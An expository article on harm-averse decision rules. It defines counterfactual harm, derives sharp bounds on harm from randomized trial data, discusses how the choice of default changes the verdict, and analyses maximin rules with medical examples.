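# Harm-averse decisions when harm can only be bounded: maximin and minimax-regret rules over all causal models that fit the experiments

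## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

A harm-averse decision rule is a way of choosing actions that puts extra weight on not leaving anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Doctors follow a similar principle, "first, do no harm", and statisticians, econometricians and AI researchers have tried to state it precisely enough for a computer to follow. The subject draws on causal inference, which studies the effects of interventions, and decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty.

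Whether a drug harmed a patient depends on how that same patient would have fared without it, which nobody observes. Even a perfect randomized trial with unlimited patients can only narrow the amount of harm to a range, so a harm-averse decision-maker needs a rule for acting when only the range is known. The maximin rule picks the action whose worst case is best, and the minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest.

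*The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three main accounts of harm in the philosophical literature. On the counterfactual account, people are harmed if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been; on the temporal account, if they are worse off than before; and on the non-comparative account, if they are badly off. A patient who dies of a disease that the treatment failed to stop is worse off than before, and badly off, but the treatment did not cause this. Only the counterfactual account distinguishes her from a patient whom the treatment killed, and the decision rules use this account. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) adopts a version under which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it.

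### Two outcomes, of which one comes to light

Statisticians describe this comparison with potential outcomes. Each person has an outcome Y0 that would follow the default action, say no treatment, and an outcome Y1 that would follow the alternative. Only one of the two can be observed for any one person. In the simplest case, an outcome is either good (1, the patient survives) or bad (0, the patient dies). Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace potential outcomes to Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments and to Rubin, who extended them to observational studies in 1974.

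Randomization gets around this for averages. Because chance decides who receives the treatment, the treated group shows how Y1 is distributed in the whole population, and the untreated group does the same for Y0. The trial therefore yields m1 and m0, the probabilities of a good outcome under the alternative and under the default, and their difference τ = m1 − m0, the average effect. These interventional data do not include the joint distribution of Y0 and Y1, which is how often each pair of values, such as Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0, occurs in the same person.

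Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between interventional and counterfactual questions with a bet from a 2017 textbook by Peters and co-authors. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. The interventional question is whether guessing heads is better or worse than guessing tails, and it is neither, since both win half the time. The counterfactual question is what you would have won if you had guessed tails on this flip, and the answer is $10,000.

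In *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Wu and Wang (2026) classify a question as interventional if the separate distributions of Y0 and Y1 suffice to answer it, and as counterfactual if the answer needs their joint distribution. The share of people whom a treatment harms depends on the joint distribution, so randomization alone does not identify it. Wu and Wang also note that joint quantities need not improve a decision when the separate distributions already capture what matters. Someone who cares only about the number of survivors doesn't need to know the share harmed, so harm-averse rules matter only if some people care about more than that.

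### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues use an example to argue that some people consider harm as well as survival. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have a survival rate of 0.8, which for treatment 1 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5. They write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. They cite no survey for this, though the preference is easy to share.

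We need a structural causal model to state the difference exactly. The model consists of observable variables, unobservable noise variables, a diagram without loops showing which variables directly cause which, and a function for each observable variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise. To answer "what if we do this?", we set the action directly and recompute everything downstream. To answer "what would have happened?", we first work out what the observed outcome implies about the noise, then change the action and recompute with that noise held fixed.

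In the example, the noise consists of three independent traits of the patient. Half of patients are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. An untreated patient survives if robust, a patient on treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 survives if not allergic. With Y1 standing for survival under the treatment being compared with no treatment, the traits sort patients as follows.

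| Share of patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| survive either way | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| survive only if treated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| survive only if untreated | 0 | 0.1 |
| die either way | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In a trial, 0.5 of untreated patients survive and 0.8 survive in each treated group, so survival rates cannot distinguish the treatments, however many patients enrol. The 0.1 in the table comes from assuming that allergy and robustness are independent. With the same three survival rates, the figure would be 0 if only fragile patients had the allergy and 0.2 if only robust patients had it.

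### Harm, benefit and the difference between them

Richens and colleagues measure how well off a person is by a utility U, which represents that person's preferences and not the agent's. They then look at how much more utility the default would have brought. Where it would have brought less, the harm is zero, so a gain in one possible case never cancels a loss in another. Averaged over everything that might happen, the harm h and benefit b of an action are

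h = E[max(0, U(Y0) − U(Y1))]

b = E[max(0, U(Y1) − U(Y0))].

If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, h is the probability that Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0, and b is the probability that Y0 = 0 and Y1 = 1.

The definition also applies to a single patient whose outcome is already known. If a patient dies on treatment 2, she must have been allergic, but her death gives no information about whether she was robust. The harm is the chance that she would have lived untreated, which is one half. A patient who dies on treatment 1 must have been both fragile and resistant, so she would have died anyway and the harm is zero. Since 20% of patients die on treatment 2, its expected harm before the outcome is known is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as in the table. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same measure to an AI system, comparing a decision the system is considering with a baseline decision.

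With graded outcomes, h adds up how much people lose instead of counting how many are harmed. Wu and Wang's harm rate is the share of people who end up worse off by any amount. If utility is years lived, a drug that shortens one patient's life by ten years has the same h as a drug that shortens ten patients' lives by one year each, but their harm rates are very different.

Theorem 1 of *Counterfactual harm* relates these quantities to what a trial can measure. For any two numbers u and v,

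max(0, u − v) − max(0, v − u) = u − v.

Put u = U(Y1) and v = U(Y0) and take averages on both sides:

b − h = E[U(Y1)] − E[U(Y0)].

This completes the proof. In the binary case, the right-hand side is τ. The theorem gives 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for treatment 2. In the coin bet, with tails as the default, guessing heads has an expected benefit of $2,500 × 2 = $5,000 and an equal expected harm.

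The right-hand side involves Y0 and Y1 only one at a time, so a trial identifies the difference between benefit and harm even though it identifies neither of them. The theorem also implies that adding the same amount to an action's benefit and harm leaves its ordinary expected utility unchanged, so someone who maximizes expected utility will accept any amount of harm in return for an equal amount of benefit.

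### Putting a price on harm

The remedy in *Counterfactual harm* is to subtract harm a second time. The harm-penalized utility of an action is its utility minus λ times its harm, where the number λ is the agent's harm aversion. The default has no harm relative to itself, so an action's advantage over the default is

b − h − λh = b − (1 + λ)h = τ − λh.

A harm-averse agent (λ > 0) departs from the default only if the expected benefit is at least (1 + λ) times the expected harm. An agent with λ = 0 maximizes expected utility, and one with a negative λ seeks harm.

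In the example, treatment 1 scores 0.8, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5. Treatment 1 is therefore the best choice for any positive λ. If treatment 1 is unavailable, treatment 2 is better than no treatment until λ reaches 3, where the penalty equals its average effect of 0.3.

Richens and colleagues consider large values of λ appropriate in medicine. They try 10 and 100 on a dose-response model that earlier researchers had fitted to data from randomized trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the top of the dose-response curve, a lower dose can remove 90% of the expected harm while giving up 2% of the average effect. The 90% figure is less certain than the 2% figure because it depends on how the model links one patient's responses at different doses, which the trials did not observe.

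Harm aversion and ordinary risk aversion can lead to different decisions. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes the average return minus a penalty on its variance never takes the certain $10. It raises the stake when the penalty is small and cancels when the penalty is larger. Cancelling makes Alice worse off whenever the market would have paid more than $80, but the variance penalty doesn't distinguish market swings from losses the assistant causes. An assistant that penalizes harm never lowers her expected return. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that ignores counterfactuals leads to needless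 harm after some change in the environment.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023) reach the same result in a different way in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*. They start with the trolley problem and the question of whether killing is worse than letting die, and they assign a value directly to each of the four groups of patients, called principal strata. Each entry in their table is the gain or loss from treating a patient in that group rather than leaving them untreated, where c is the cost of treatment, u_g is the gain from preventing a bad outcome and u_l is the loss from causing one.

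| | Would survive untreated (Y0 = 1) | Would die untreated (Y0 = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive treated (Y1 = 1) | Harmless: −c | Useful: u_g − c |
| Would die treated (Y1 = 0) | Harmful: −u_l − c | Useless: −c |

In both cells of the bottom row, the doctor treats and the patient dies, so a utility that depends only on the decision and the observed outcome must value them equally. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead set u_l above u_g to express "do no harm". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) calls any utility that depends on what would have happened under other decisions a counterfactual utility.

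To translate between the two notations, weight each cell by the share of patients in it. Useful treatments have share b, harmful ones have share h, and every patient incurs the cost, so treating everyone gains

u_g b − u_l h − c = u_g τ − (u_l − u_g)h − c.

With c = 0, u_g = 1 and u_l = 1 + λ, this becomes τ − λh, the advantage in harm-penalized utility. In general, λ = u_l/u_g − 1, since only the ratio of the two weights matters when treatment is free. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* includes a numerical illustration with u_g = 0.8 and u_l = 1, which gives a harm aversion of λ = 0.25. With a positive cost, treatment is worthwhile when τ − λh is at least c/u_g.

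### Worse off than what?

Harm in this sense always needs a baseline. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Compared with a world in which she gives them to him, this counts as harm because he would have been happier with them, yet she seems merely to have failed to benefit him. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she does seem to have harmed him. The outcomes and utilities are the same in both cases, and the difference is what Alice ought to do by default.

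Richens and colleagues therefore treat the default as an input that the analyst must supply, just as anyone measuring a treatment effect must say what the comparison group receives. They describe several cases in which ordinary language implies the choice. If guidelines require treatment 1 but a doctor leaves the patient untreated and the patient dies, the natural default is treatment 1, so the doctor did harm. If a bystander with no duty of care does nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is doing nothing, so the harm is zero. The default can also be a policy, even one that picks actions at random.

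The verdict depends heavily on the choice of default. The same three traits that gave treatment 2 a harm of 0.1 imply the following expected harms under other defaults.

| Default | Harm of giving nothing | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 as standard care | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 as standard care | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
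| A policy that gives treatment 1 to a random half and nothing to the rest | 0.15 | 0 | 0.13 |

When treatment 2 is standard care, a harm-averse doctor prefers treatment 2, even though the patients and the drugs have not changed. Of the 20% who die on treatment 1, four in five are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived on it, so they now count as harmed by treatment 1. When two treatments have equal survival rates, a harm-averse doctor prefers whichever is already standard.

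Using standard care as the default also makes the standard treatment harmless by definition, which sounds absurd to the family of a patient who died of an allergic reaction to it. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and implies no moral approval. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed this patient is comparing the outcome with what would have happened without treatment, and on that comparison treatment 2 does harm. This answers the family's objection, but the analyst still has to work out which question people are asking, and a doctor, a regulator and a patient may well be asking different ones.

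Even with the default settled, a simple comparison can miss a harm when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. For example, Alice robs Bob of his clubs, but Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so Alice's theft does zero harm compared with her not stealing. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for such cases that holds Eve's conduct at what it actually was, so that the theft counts as harmful. The analyst must again choose whether to use it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead say that an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than some alternative outcome and also falls below a default utility. Their technical definition of cause allows for backup causes like Eve. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends this approach to amounts of harm by taking the largest shortfall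 over the alternatives. By this measure even treatment 1 does some harm, because some of the patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2.

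## The range of harm that the same experiments allow

Treatment 2's harm of 0.1 rests on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent, which no trial of the treatment can check. A harm-averse rule that relies only on trial results has to work for every causal model that reproduces those results. Such models can differ in their noise variables, their functions and the steps between action and outcome, but harm depends only on the joint distribution of Y0 and Y1, which statisticians call a coupling of their separate distributions. If every coupling belongs to some causal model, searching over couplings is enough to find the range of harm.

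### Every coupling has a causal model

Every causal model implies a coupling of Y0 and Y1, because once we fix a patient's noise, the model's functions determine what would happen to her under each action.

For the other direction, start from any coupling whose separate distributions match the trial. Let each patient's noise be a list (e0, e1) of her outcomes under the default and under the alternative, and draw the list from the chosen coupling. Let the function for the outcome look up the entry for the action A that the patient receives:

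Y = e_A.

Setting the action to 0 produces the outcome e0, and setting it to 1 produces e1. The model reproduces both arms of the trial, and its joint distribution of Y0 and Y1 is the coupling we started from.

Richens and colleagues use the same construction, with an independent entry for each action, to prove that any set of outcome distributions has a model that fits it. The entries don't have to be independent. The paper's definition of a structural causal model requires independence only between the noise of different variables, and e0 and e1 are both part of the noise of one variable, the outcome, so they can depend on each other in any way.

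The argument doesn't assume that each patient's outcomes with and without the drug are fixed in advance. It proves only that trial results cannot rule out a coupling of those outcomes. Knowledge of how the drug works might rule it out, which would narrow the range of harm.

The construction extends to models with many variables. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) relies on a 2022 theorem by Zhang and co-authors, which shows that any causal model whose variables have finitely many values can be replaced by one with finitely many noise values that gives the same answer to every counterfactual question. Each noise value picks one function from a variable's causes to that variable's values. A binary action and a binary outcome allow four such functions, one for each type of patient in the earlier comparison of treatments 1 and 2. Sorting patients into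 these four types therefore loses no information relevant to harm.

### When outcomes are only good or bad

Let h be the share of patients who survive only if untreated. The trial fixes m0 and m1, and the four shares must add up to 1, so choosing h determines the other three. In the running example, m0 is 0.5 and m1 is 0.8.

| Share of patients who | In general | Smallest harm in the example | Largest harm in the example |
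|---|---|---|---|
| survive either way | m0 − h | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| survive only if treated | m1 − m0 + h | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| survive only if untreated | h | 0 | 0.2 |
| die either way | 1 − m1 − h | 0.2 | 0 |

A share cannot be negative, and this is the only restriction left. It gives four inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ m0 − m1, h ≤ m0 and h ≤ 1 − m1. Together they say that

h_lo = max(0, m0 − m1) and h_hi = min(m0, 1 − m1).

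Every value of h in between is also possible, since each gives a valid table. The treatment cannot harm more people than would survive without it, or more than die with it. If the treatment lowers survival, it must harm at least as many people as the drop in the number of survivors.

Two simple models produce the extremes of 0 and 0.2. In both, patients have severity scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and untreated patients survive if their score is below 0.5. In the harmless model, treated patients survive if their score is below 0.8, so the treatment rescues the moderately ill and changes nothing for anyone else. In the most harmful model, treated patients survive if their score is 0.2 or more, so the treatment saves everyone who would have died and kills two in five of those who would have lived. A trial would find the same survival rates in either model, 0.5 without treatment and 0.8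 with it. Treatment 1 from the earlier example has the same shares as the harmless model, and treatment 2 is halfway between the extremes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call these limits Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who studied in the 1930s what separate distributions imply about a joint one. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) derived them in causal models for the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that an outcome would occur with a cause and would not occur without it. Harm is the same quantity with the default as the cause and survival as the outcome. They also proved that the bounds are sharp, meaning that only further data or assumptions can narrow them.

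The range can be wide even when a trial finds almost no difference between treatments. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, cite a lung cancer trial, KEYNOTE-189, in which 67.2% of patients on pembrolizumab plus chemotherapy had a severe adverse event, compared with 65.8% of the placebo group. If these percentages are exact, the share of patients who had a severe event because of pembrolizumab, and would have avoided one on the placebo, is between 1.4% and 34.2%.

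The width h_hi − h_lo is the smallest of m0, 1 − m0, m1 and 1 − m1, so it never exceeds one half. It reaches one half in an example from *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022), where half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The new design may affect nobody, or it may win over everyone who would not have clicked and lose everyone who would have. The range is narrow when the bad outcome is rare. If only 1% of treated patients die, the treatment cannot have killed more than 1%. Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single number only if, in every group that can be distinguished in the data, one of the two actions gives everyone the same outcome.

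For a patient who has already died on the treatment, the trial can be even less informative. The chance that she would have lived untreated is the share of patients harmed divided by the share who die on the treatment, h/(1 − m1). In the running example this ranges from 0/0.2 = 0 to 0.2/0.2 = 1, so her family can learn nothing from the trial about whether the treatment killed her. The trial is more informative when the treatment raises the death rate. Tian and Pearl show that the chance is then at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate without it. So if the treatment more than doubles the death rate, it probably killed a patient who died on it, if we know nothing else about her. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before assigning legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl consider this a conservative reading of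 the "more probable than not" standard, because the true chance can be well above the lower bound.

### Graded outcomes

With graded outcomes, harm is the average amount of utility that people lose, and the binary result does most of the work. Choose a threshold t and call an outcome good if its utility is above t. Someone who would have a utility of 7 by default and 4 under the alternative is harmed at every threshold from 4 up to 7, and the length of that stretch is her loss of 3. Expected harm is therefore the probability of harm at threshold t, added up over all thresholds. With m0(t) and m1(t) as the probabilities of a utility above t, the probability of harm at t is between

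max(0, m0(t) − m1(t)) and min(m0(t), 1 − m1(t)).

Adding these limits up over t bounds the expected harm. The bounds cannot be tightened, because one coupling reaches all the lower limits at once and another reaches all the upper ones. To describe these couplings, let Q0(s) be the utility at rank s under the default, so that a share s of people would have that utility or less, and let Q1(s) be the corresponding utility under the alternative.

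The lower limits come from matching ranks, so that whoever does best under one action also does best under the other. A person of rank s is then harmed at threshold t if s is above 1 − m0(t) but no higher than 1 − m1(t), and the length of that interval is the lower limit. The upper limits come from reversing ranks, which pairs the best outcomes under one action with the worst under the other. The people with good outcomes under the default are the top m0(t) by rank, the people with bad outcomes under the alternative are the top 1 − m1(t), and the two groups overlap as much as their sizes permit. Hence

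h_lo = ∫ max(0, Q0(s) − Q1(s)) ds

h_hi = ∫ max(0, Q0(s) − Q1(1 − s)) ds,

with s running from 0 to 1. If part of the population follows one coupling and the rest follows the other, harm is a weighted average of the two extremes, so every value in between is possible.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare three ways to handle tuberculosis in a hypothetical example from *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a full cure without side effects) and use the ranks as utilities. Of every six untreated patients, one has outcome 1 and five have outcome 4, latent tuberculosis. On strong antibiotics, three in six get outcome 2, an extensively drug-resistant infection, and three get outcome 5, a cure with side effects. On weak antibiotics, five in six get outcome 3, a less resistant infection, and one gets outcome 6. The average utility is 3.5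 in all three cases, so the average effects are zero and average benefit equals average harm in every comparison.

To compare strong antibiotics with no treatment, we can list the six patients' outcomes from lowest to highest. They are 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 without treatment and 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 on strong antibiotics. If we match the lists in this order, the second and third patients each lose 2, for an expected harm of 4/6. If we reverse the second list, three patients who would have had 4 get 2 instead, for an expected harm of 6/6. The other comparisons work the same way.

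| Comparison | Expected harm | Share of patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics against no treatment | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics against strong antibiotics | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics against no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

In this example, the same couplings produce the extremes in both columns, but that is not true in general. Suppose that utilities are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 1 to 10 under both the default and the alternative. The coupling that reverses ranks harms half the population, with losses of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so expected harm is 2.5, the highest possible. Another coupling lowers everyone by one step, except those at the bottom, who move to the top. It harms nine people in ten, the largest share possible, but expected harm is only 0.9.

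The share of people harmed therefore needs its own bounds. Fan and Park studied them in 2010, building on earlier work by Makarov, and Kallus gives a version that covers any numerical outcome. It starts from the difference

P(Y1 < y) − P(Y0 ≤ y).

The largest value of this difference over all y is the smallest possible share harmed, and 1 plus its smallest value is the largest possible share harmed. Code for these bounds should keep the inequality strict in the first term and weak in the second. If both are weak, the upper bound for the running example is 0.7 instead of 0.2.

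The relevant range depends on what the decision-maker cares about. Harm-penalized utility uses expected harm, so its range comes from the quantile formulas. A regulator who wants to limit how many people a drug leaves even slightly worse off needs the bounds on the share of people harmed. In the binary case, the two ranges are the same.

### Several actions and one default

A doctor usually has more than two options, and each alternative has its own range of harm relative to the default. As long as every alternative is measured against the same fixed default action, a high harm for one treatment doesn't limit the possible harm of another, which makes the ranges easier to use.

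Suppose there are two alternatives, with outcomes Y1 and Y2. Any coupling of Y0 with Y1 can be combined with any coupling of Y0 with Y2. We first draw Y0, then draw Y1 from its distribution given Y0 in the first coupling, and separately draw Y2 from its distribution given Y0 in the second. The resulting joint distribution of all three outcomes contains both couplings, so each alternative has the same harm as in its own coupling. A noise list (e0, e1, e2) turns this distribution into a causal model, and the procedure works for any number of alternatives.

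In the running example, treatments 1 and 2 can each have any harm from 0 to 0.2, regardless of the other's harm. Richens and colleagues prove something similar as a step toward their result about objectives that ignore counterfactuals. They start from a model in which all outcomes are independent, then raise or lower one action's harm while keeping the trial data and every other action's harm the same.

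Gluing fails once we also compare the alternatives with each other. Suppose that 0.8 of patients survive on each treatment, and that, relative to no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 0.2 of patients. Then everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have died untreated, and everyone who dies on treatment 2 would have lived untreated. Nobody dies on both, so switching patients from treatment 1 to treatment 2 harms exactly 0.2 of them. The survival rates alone would allow this harm to be anything from 0 to 0.2, but the two comparisons with no treatment determine it.

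The tuberculosis example has the same problem, since the three upper limits in its table cannot all hold together. Strong and weak antibiotics each do the most harm relative to no treatment only if they cure the patients who would die untreated. But weak antibiotics do the most harm relative to strong ones only if the patients they cure would have had a resistant infection on strong antibiotics. Strong antibiotics would then have to both cure the same patients and leave them with a resistant infection, which is impossible.

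The difficulty returns when the default picks actions at random, because harm is then an average over comparisons with several actions. Suppose the default gives treatment 1 to a random half of patients and nothing to the rest. The harm of giving nothing is half the share of patients who survive only with treatment 1, and the harm of treatment 1 is half the share who survive only without it. The average effect fixes the difference between those shares at 0.3, so the two harms always differ by 0.15 and rise and fall together.

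### Linear programs for larger models

With four types of patient, we can find the range of harm by hand. For larger problems, researchers use linear programming, a standard method for minimizing or maximizing a weighted sum whose unknowns must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the shares of people of each type. The equations come from the data, the inequalities require that no share be negative, and harm is the sum of some of the shares. Minimizing harm and then maximizing it gives the two ends of the range.

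Tian and Pearl set the problem up this way, but with eight types, because they also record which action people take when free to choose. This lets an analyst combine a trial with observational data. Tian and Pearl derived their bounds with a program Balke wrote in 1995, which takes the problem in symbols and returns formulas. The bounds are sharp because a linear program searches every admissible distribution. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the approach to treatments and outcomes with more than two values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) adds partial knowledge of the causal structure as further restrictions, which can only narrow the range.

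The number of types grows quickly. Three actions and six outcomes, as in the tuberculosis example, allow 6³ = 216 types. When harm is measured relative to a single default, gluing splits the problem into one small linear program per alternative, each with 36 unknowns. There is no such shortcut for an outcome with many causes. An outcome with two values and five binary causes has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible functions from causes to outcome. If a model also has several independent noise variables, their probabilities multiply, and the problem is no longer linear.

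Bellot and Dhir try to avoid solving a new problem each time. They generate random causal models from a distribution that covers every model with finitely many outcome values, and they train a neural network to predict the answer to a counterfactual question from data each model produces. They prove that, as the data grow, the spread of the network's predictions converges to the true range. In tests with 400 observations, the network's intervals averaged 0.63 in width, the same as those from an existing sampling method, and took about 25 milliseconds to compute instead of 1.5 seconds. These tests used only two binary variables, for which exact formulas already exist, so they check the method but don't show how well it works on the large models that need it.

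### Harm along separate pathways

A cancer drug may shrink the tumour while its toxicity damages the patient's health, and a single figure for harm does not separate these effects. Yan and colleagues split the share of people harmed into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through an intermediate variable such as toxicity. Their definitions use nested potential outcomes such as Y(1, M(0)), the health a patient would have on the drug if her toxicity stayed at the level it would have had under standard care.

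Direct harm is the probability that the drug leaves her worse off even with toxicity held at its standard-care level (Y(1, M(0)) is worse than Y(0, M(0))). Indirect harm is the probability that the change in toxicity leaves her worse off (Y(1, M(1)) is worse than Y(1, M(0))). Total harm is, as before, the probability that Y(1, M(1)) is worse than Y(0, M(0)).

The two parts do not add up to the total. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the population consists of two equal groups.

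| | Y(0, M(0)) | Y(1, M(0)) | Y(1, M(1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Direct harm is one half, because the first step hurts group 1, and indirect harm is one half, because the second step hurts group 2. Total harm is zero because everyone ends up where they started, but a doctor who could prevent the toxicity would want to know about the direct and indirect harms.

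Yan and colleagues find the range of each kind of harm by applying Makarov's bounds to the two outcomes that define it. This requires the distribution of Y(1, M(0)), which an ordinary trial can't measure, because it doesn't give people the drug while holding their toxicity at the level it would have had without the drug. They calculate the distribution by assuming, among other things, that no unrecorded factor influences both toxicity and health. Randomizing the drug doesn't guarantee this, because the trial doesn't randomize toxicity. The bounds on total harm need no such assumption, so they are more trustworthy than the bounds on its parts.

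The pathway bounds are the tightest that the two separate distributions allow, but data on the intermediate variable sometimes narrow them further. If toxicity has the same fixed value for every patient, with or without the drug, indirect harm must be zero. But the formula uses only the distributions of health, so its upper limit stays above zero unless health is certain.

Pathway harm also depends on the level at which the analyst holds the intermediate variable, which in the golf club example is Eve's conduct. Richens and colleagues hold it at its actual level, where Eve stole nothing, so they count Alice's theft of Bob's clubs as harmful. Yan and colleagues hold it at its level under the default, where Alice does not rob Bob but Eve does. Bob loses his clubs in all three of the outcomes they compare, so direct, indirect and total harm are all zero.

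## The maximin rule, which assumes the largest possible harm

The most direct way to act on a range of possible harm is to assume the largest harm the trial allows. For each action, a maximin decision-maker finds the lowest harm-penalized utility across all causal models compatible with the trial, then chooses the action whose lowest utility is highest.

### Scoring each action at its worst

The trial fixes the expected utility of an action a, so when λ is positive the worst model is the one with the most harm, and the action's score is

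E[U(Y_a)] − λ·h_hi(a).

The default action does no harm relative to itself, so its score is its expected utility. We score each action separately, so the worst model for one action may differ from the worst model for another.

With one alternative and outcomes that are only good or bad, the alternative scores m1 − λ·min(m0, 1 − m1) and the default scores m0. A maximin doctor therefore treats when

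τ ≥ λ·min(m0, 1 − m1).

If m0 + m1 is at most 1, then m0 is the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets, and the condition becomes

m1 ≥ (1 + λ)·m0.

If m0 + m1 is more than 1, then 1 − m1 is the smaller. The average effect is also the drop in the failure rate, (1 − m0) − (1 − m1), so the condition becomes

1 − m1 ≤ (1 − m0)/(1 + λ).

So when survival is low the treatment must multiply the survival rate by at least 1 + λ, and when survival is high it must divide the death rate by at least 1 + λ. The doctor can compute both ratios and treat if either reaches 1 + λ, without checking which case she is in, because a number is at least as large as the smaller of two others whenever it is at least as large as one of them.

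The table gives the lowest survival rate on the treatment at which she treats.

| Survival without treatment | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The required improvement is largest, at λ/(2 + λ), when survival without treatment is 1/(2 + λ), so an average effect of that size is enough at any baseline. This is one third for λ = 1 and five sixths for λ = 10, which hardly any drug achieves. Ten was the smaller of the two positive values that Richens and colleagues tried on the antipsychotic, but they had a fitted model that gave a single figure for harm. Someone who chose λ = 10 with known harm in mind would probably find it far too severe when applied to the largest possible harm.

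Ben-Michael and colleagues obtain the same rule in their own notation and include a cost of treatment c. Their Corollary 3.2 says that when causing a bad outcome is worse than failing to prevent one (u_l > u_g), the doctor should treat if

m1 ≥ (u_l/u_g)·m0 + c/u_g, when m0 + m1 < 1,

m1 ≥ (u_g/u_l)·m0 + (u_l − u_g + c)/u_l, otherwise.

With c = 0 and u_l/u_g = 1 + λ, the upper line is the condition on survival rates. The lower line becomes m1 ≥ (m0 + λ)/(1 + λ), and subtracting both sides from 1 gives the condition on death rates.

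The corollary also covers people who mind harm less than missed benefit, for whom λ is negative. Harm then counts in an action's favour, so their worst case is the smallest possible harm, and the rule becomes "treat when τ is at least c/u_g". Someone with λ = 0 follows the same rule, so under maximin a tolerance for harm doesn't change the decision.

### From counterfactual preferences to trial data

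Harm aversion is a preference about what would have happened to the same person under the other treatment choice, which can't be observed in any trial. Yet the maximin rule uses only the two survival rates, m0 and m1. Theorem 3.1 of Ben-Michael and colleagues establishes more generally that the worst-case loss of a treatment policy, compared with never treating, always treating or the best policy in each model, is a constant minus a weighted sum of these two rates among the people the policy treats.

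The weights have a simple reading. When survival is high, treating beats not treating in the worst case by

(1 − m0) − (1 + λ)(1 − m1),

which is what we would write down for a doctor who counts a death after treatment as 1 + λ times as bad as a death without it. In the worst model, everyone who dies on the treatment would have lived without it, so the maximin doctor blames the treatment for every death that follows it. When survival is low, the corresponding expression is m1 − (1 + λ)m0. In that worst model the treatment kills everyone who would have lived, so the doctor counts each survivor in the untreated arm 1 + λ times.

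An ordinary utility over actions and outcomes could reproduce either half of the rule but not both, because the weights change when m0 + m1 passes 1.

In the running example, both treatments cut the death rate from 0.5 to 0.2, a factor of 2.5. The maximin doctor assumes that all 20% who die on a treatment would have lived without it, so she gives either one only when λ is at most 1.5. In fact, nobody who dies on treatment 1 would have lived without it, and only half of those who die on treatment 2 would have. A doctor who knew the true models would always give treatment 1 and would give treatment 2, on its own, up to λ = 3. At λ = 2 the maximin doctor withholds both, although treatment 1 would save 30% of patients and harm nobody.

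Below λ = 1.5, the two treatments have the same score, so she may pick treatment 2 even when treatment 1 saves just as many people without killing anyone. Any rule that relies only on survival rates can make the same mistake.

### More than two actions

When outcomes are only good or bad, an alternative's score is m_a − λ·min(m0, 1 − m_a), where m_a is its survival rate. A higher survival rate raises the first term and never raises the harm that we subtract, so the alternative with the highest survival rate has the highest score whatever the value of λ. Harm aversion therefore affects only whether to leave the default.

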